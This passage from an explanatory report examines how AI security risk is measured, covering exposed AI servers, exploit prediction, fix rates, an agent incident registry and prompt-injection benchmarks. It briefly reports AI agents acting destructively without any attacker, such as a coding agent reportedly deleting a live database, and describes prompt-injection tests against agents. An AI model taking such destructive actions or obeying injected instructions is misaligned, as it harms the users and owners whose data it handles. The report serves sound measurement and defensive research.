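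The servers' average age closely matched the age of their software, so most owners had apparently installed Ollama once and never updated it. The researchers saw the same pattern on 2,500 exposed servers running Chroma, a database that stores text for AI applications. They used a language model to sort a sample of the documents, and it flagged personal and company data. No human checked the results, and the researchers advise taking them "with a large pinch of salt".

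Of the 1,467 exposed MCP servers, 70 offered a tool for running database queries. If such a server has no login, anyone can copy or perhaps change the data without exploiting a flaw. Another 39 servers held agents' long-term memories, which can include past conversations, and some gave access to medical records. Those few servers could easily pose more risk than thousands of Ollama machines that run only a public model.

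Scans can also mislead. The number of visible Chinese Ollama servers dropped suddenly in early 2025, and Girnus and colleagues don't know why. They also found more than 35,000 copies of ComfyUI, an interface for image generators, but suspect that one cloud provider installs it automatically. Scans are of little use for judging AI coding tools because they miss programmers' laptops and servers inside company networks.

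### Measures that could add to the count

#### Predicted attacks

EPSS helps estimate the second quantity in the formula. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* advises security teams to stop reporting raw CVE counts to boards, and to fix flaws with confirmed attacks first and those with high EPSS scores next. The advice is sensible, and it is notable because Trend Micro is behind TrendAI's widely quoted counts.

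EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw somewhere, not how likely they are to break into a particular server. It covers only flaws with CVE numbers. Because it is trained on detected attacks, it may underrate flaws in coding tools, where attacks are hard to notice.

A cut-off such as Gamblin's 10% can also leave out a lot of risk. Suppose each of the 7,726 GitHub flaws that he doesn't consider actionable had a 0.5% chance of exploitation. Attackers would then exploit about 39 of them, nearly as many as the 47 flaws above the cut-off. A company can't predict which 39, so it still makes sense to start with the 47.

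#### Fixes

CVE totals include both fixed and unfixed flaws, but finding a flaw is good news only if someone fixes it. Lbath and colleagues collected figures for several programmes on the share of reports that led to a fix.

| Programme | How the reports arrive | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Carefully selected | 94% |
| Project Zero, Google's research team | Carefully selected | 93% |
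| OSS-Fuzz, automated tests of open-source code | Built into the developers' own work | 71% within 90 days |
| syzbot, automated tests of operating systems | In bulk | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 25% |
| XBOW, an AI agent on a bug bounty platform | In bulk | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent without that review | In bulk | 5% |

These programmes cover different software and report different kinds of bugs, so the way a report arrives can't explain all of the gap. Big Sleep had sent only 87 reports, and some of Anthropic's were probably too recent for the bugs to have been fixed. Still, syzbot's low rate predates language models, which suggests that maintainers have long struggled to handle large numbers of reports.

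Time to fix is a useful measure alongside the vulnerability count, but the published medians usually leave out flaws that never get a fix, so a programme could ignore its hardest cases and still look fast. The Zero Day Initiative's median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series and well above the initiative's 120-day deadline, but it is based on only 28 fixed cases from six weeks.

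Someone also has to install the fix. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. A combined measure, such as the share of exposed servers still running a vulnerable version 30 days after a fix is released, would measure risk better than either the number of flaws or how quickly developers fix them.

#### Incidents

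In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue incidents involving AI agents, including those without a CVE. They gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates and kept 487 records. They classify each record as real harm or a demonstration. The reported deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 counts as harm. CVE-2025-32711, a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, counts only as a demonstration because nobody has documented a customer losing data.

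In 184 of the records, someone suffered real harm. In 81 cases, a generative AI agent acted and caused harm, and 34 of those (42%) involved no attacker. Most such failures could never appear in a vulnerability count, because the agent did something destructive on its own.

Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The registry's contents also depend on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, 24% involved harm, but the share rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are left out. The registry is best for learning what kinds of failure happen. A company could work out its own agents' failure rate by recording how many tasks they complete. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

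#### Tests of prompt injection

Researchers can also attack agents in a controlled setting and measure how often the attacks succeed. AgentDojo has 629 security tests and checks what the agent did to its simulated environment, not just what it wrote. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 tools that a user might ask for with each of 62 attacks, which makes 1,054 tests.

Unlike a CVE count, a success rate has a denominator, so people can compare two versions of a product fairly. But a product with a low rate isn't necessarily safe. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, and an attacker can easily send 100 emails. The tests also cover only part of the problem. Kumar and colleagues matched InjecAgent to their registry and found that it covered three of the registry's twelve kinds of system and none of the failures that occurred without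 an attacker.

#### An AI tag

The AI tags that the CVE Program's working group has proposed would need separate fields for the product, the author of the faulty code and the finder. Lbath and colleagues recommend that records name the tool used to discover a vulnerability, which would cover at least the finder.

Issuers would have to fill in the tag honestly and consistently, and many wouldn't know who or what wrote the code. In the first years, a rise in tagged records would mostly mean that more issuers had started using the tag. Even a perfect tag would only improve the count, which doesn't measure exposure or loss.

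### Questions for a headline figure

Suppose a headline announces that AI vulnerabilities have tripled. These questions would help a reader decide what to make of it:

- Are these flaws in AI software, flaws in code that AI wrote, or flaws that AI found?
- How many were there at the start, and did the same rules produce both numbers?
- How much did the count for all software grow over the same period?
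- When did people find the flaws, and how many are old advisories with new CVE numbers?
- What share of the records has a severity score, and who assigned it?
- Does "exploited" mean an attack on a real victim, an attempt on a decoy, published demonstration code or a forecast?
- How many systems can an attacker reach, and what could the attacker take or do there?
- How many of the flaws have a fix, and how many owners have installed it?
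- Which problems did the count leave out because they have no CVE number?
- What does the organisation that published the figure sell?
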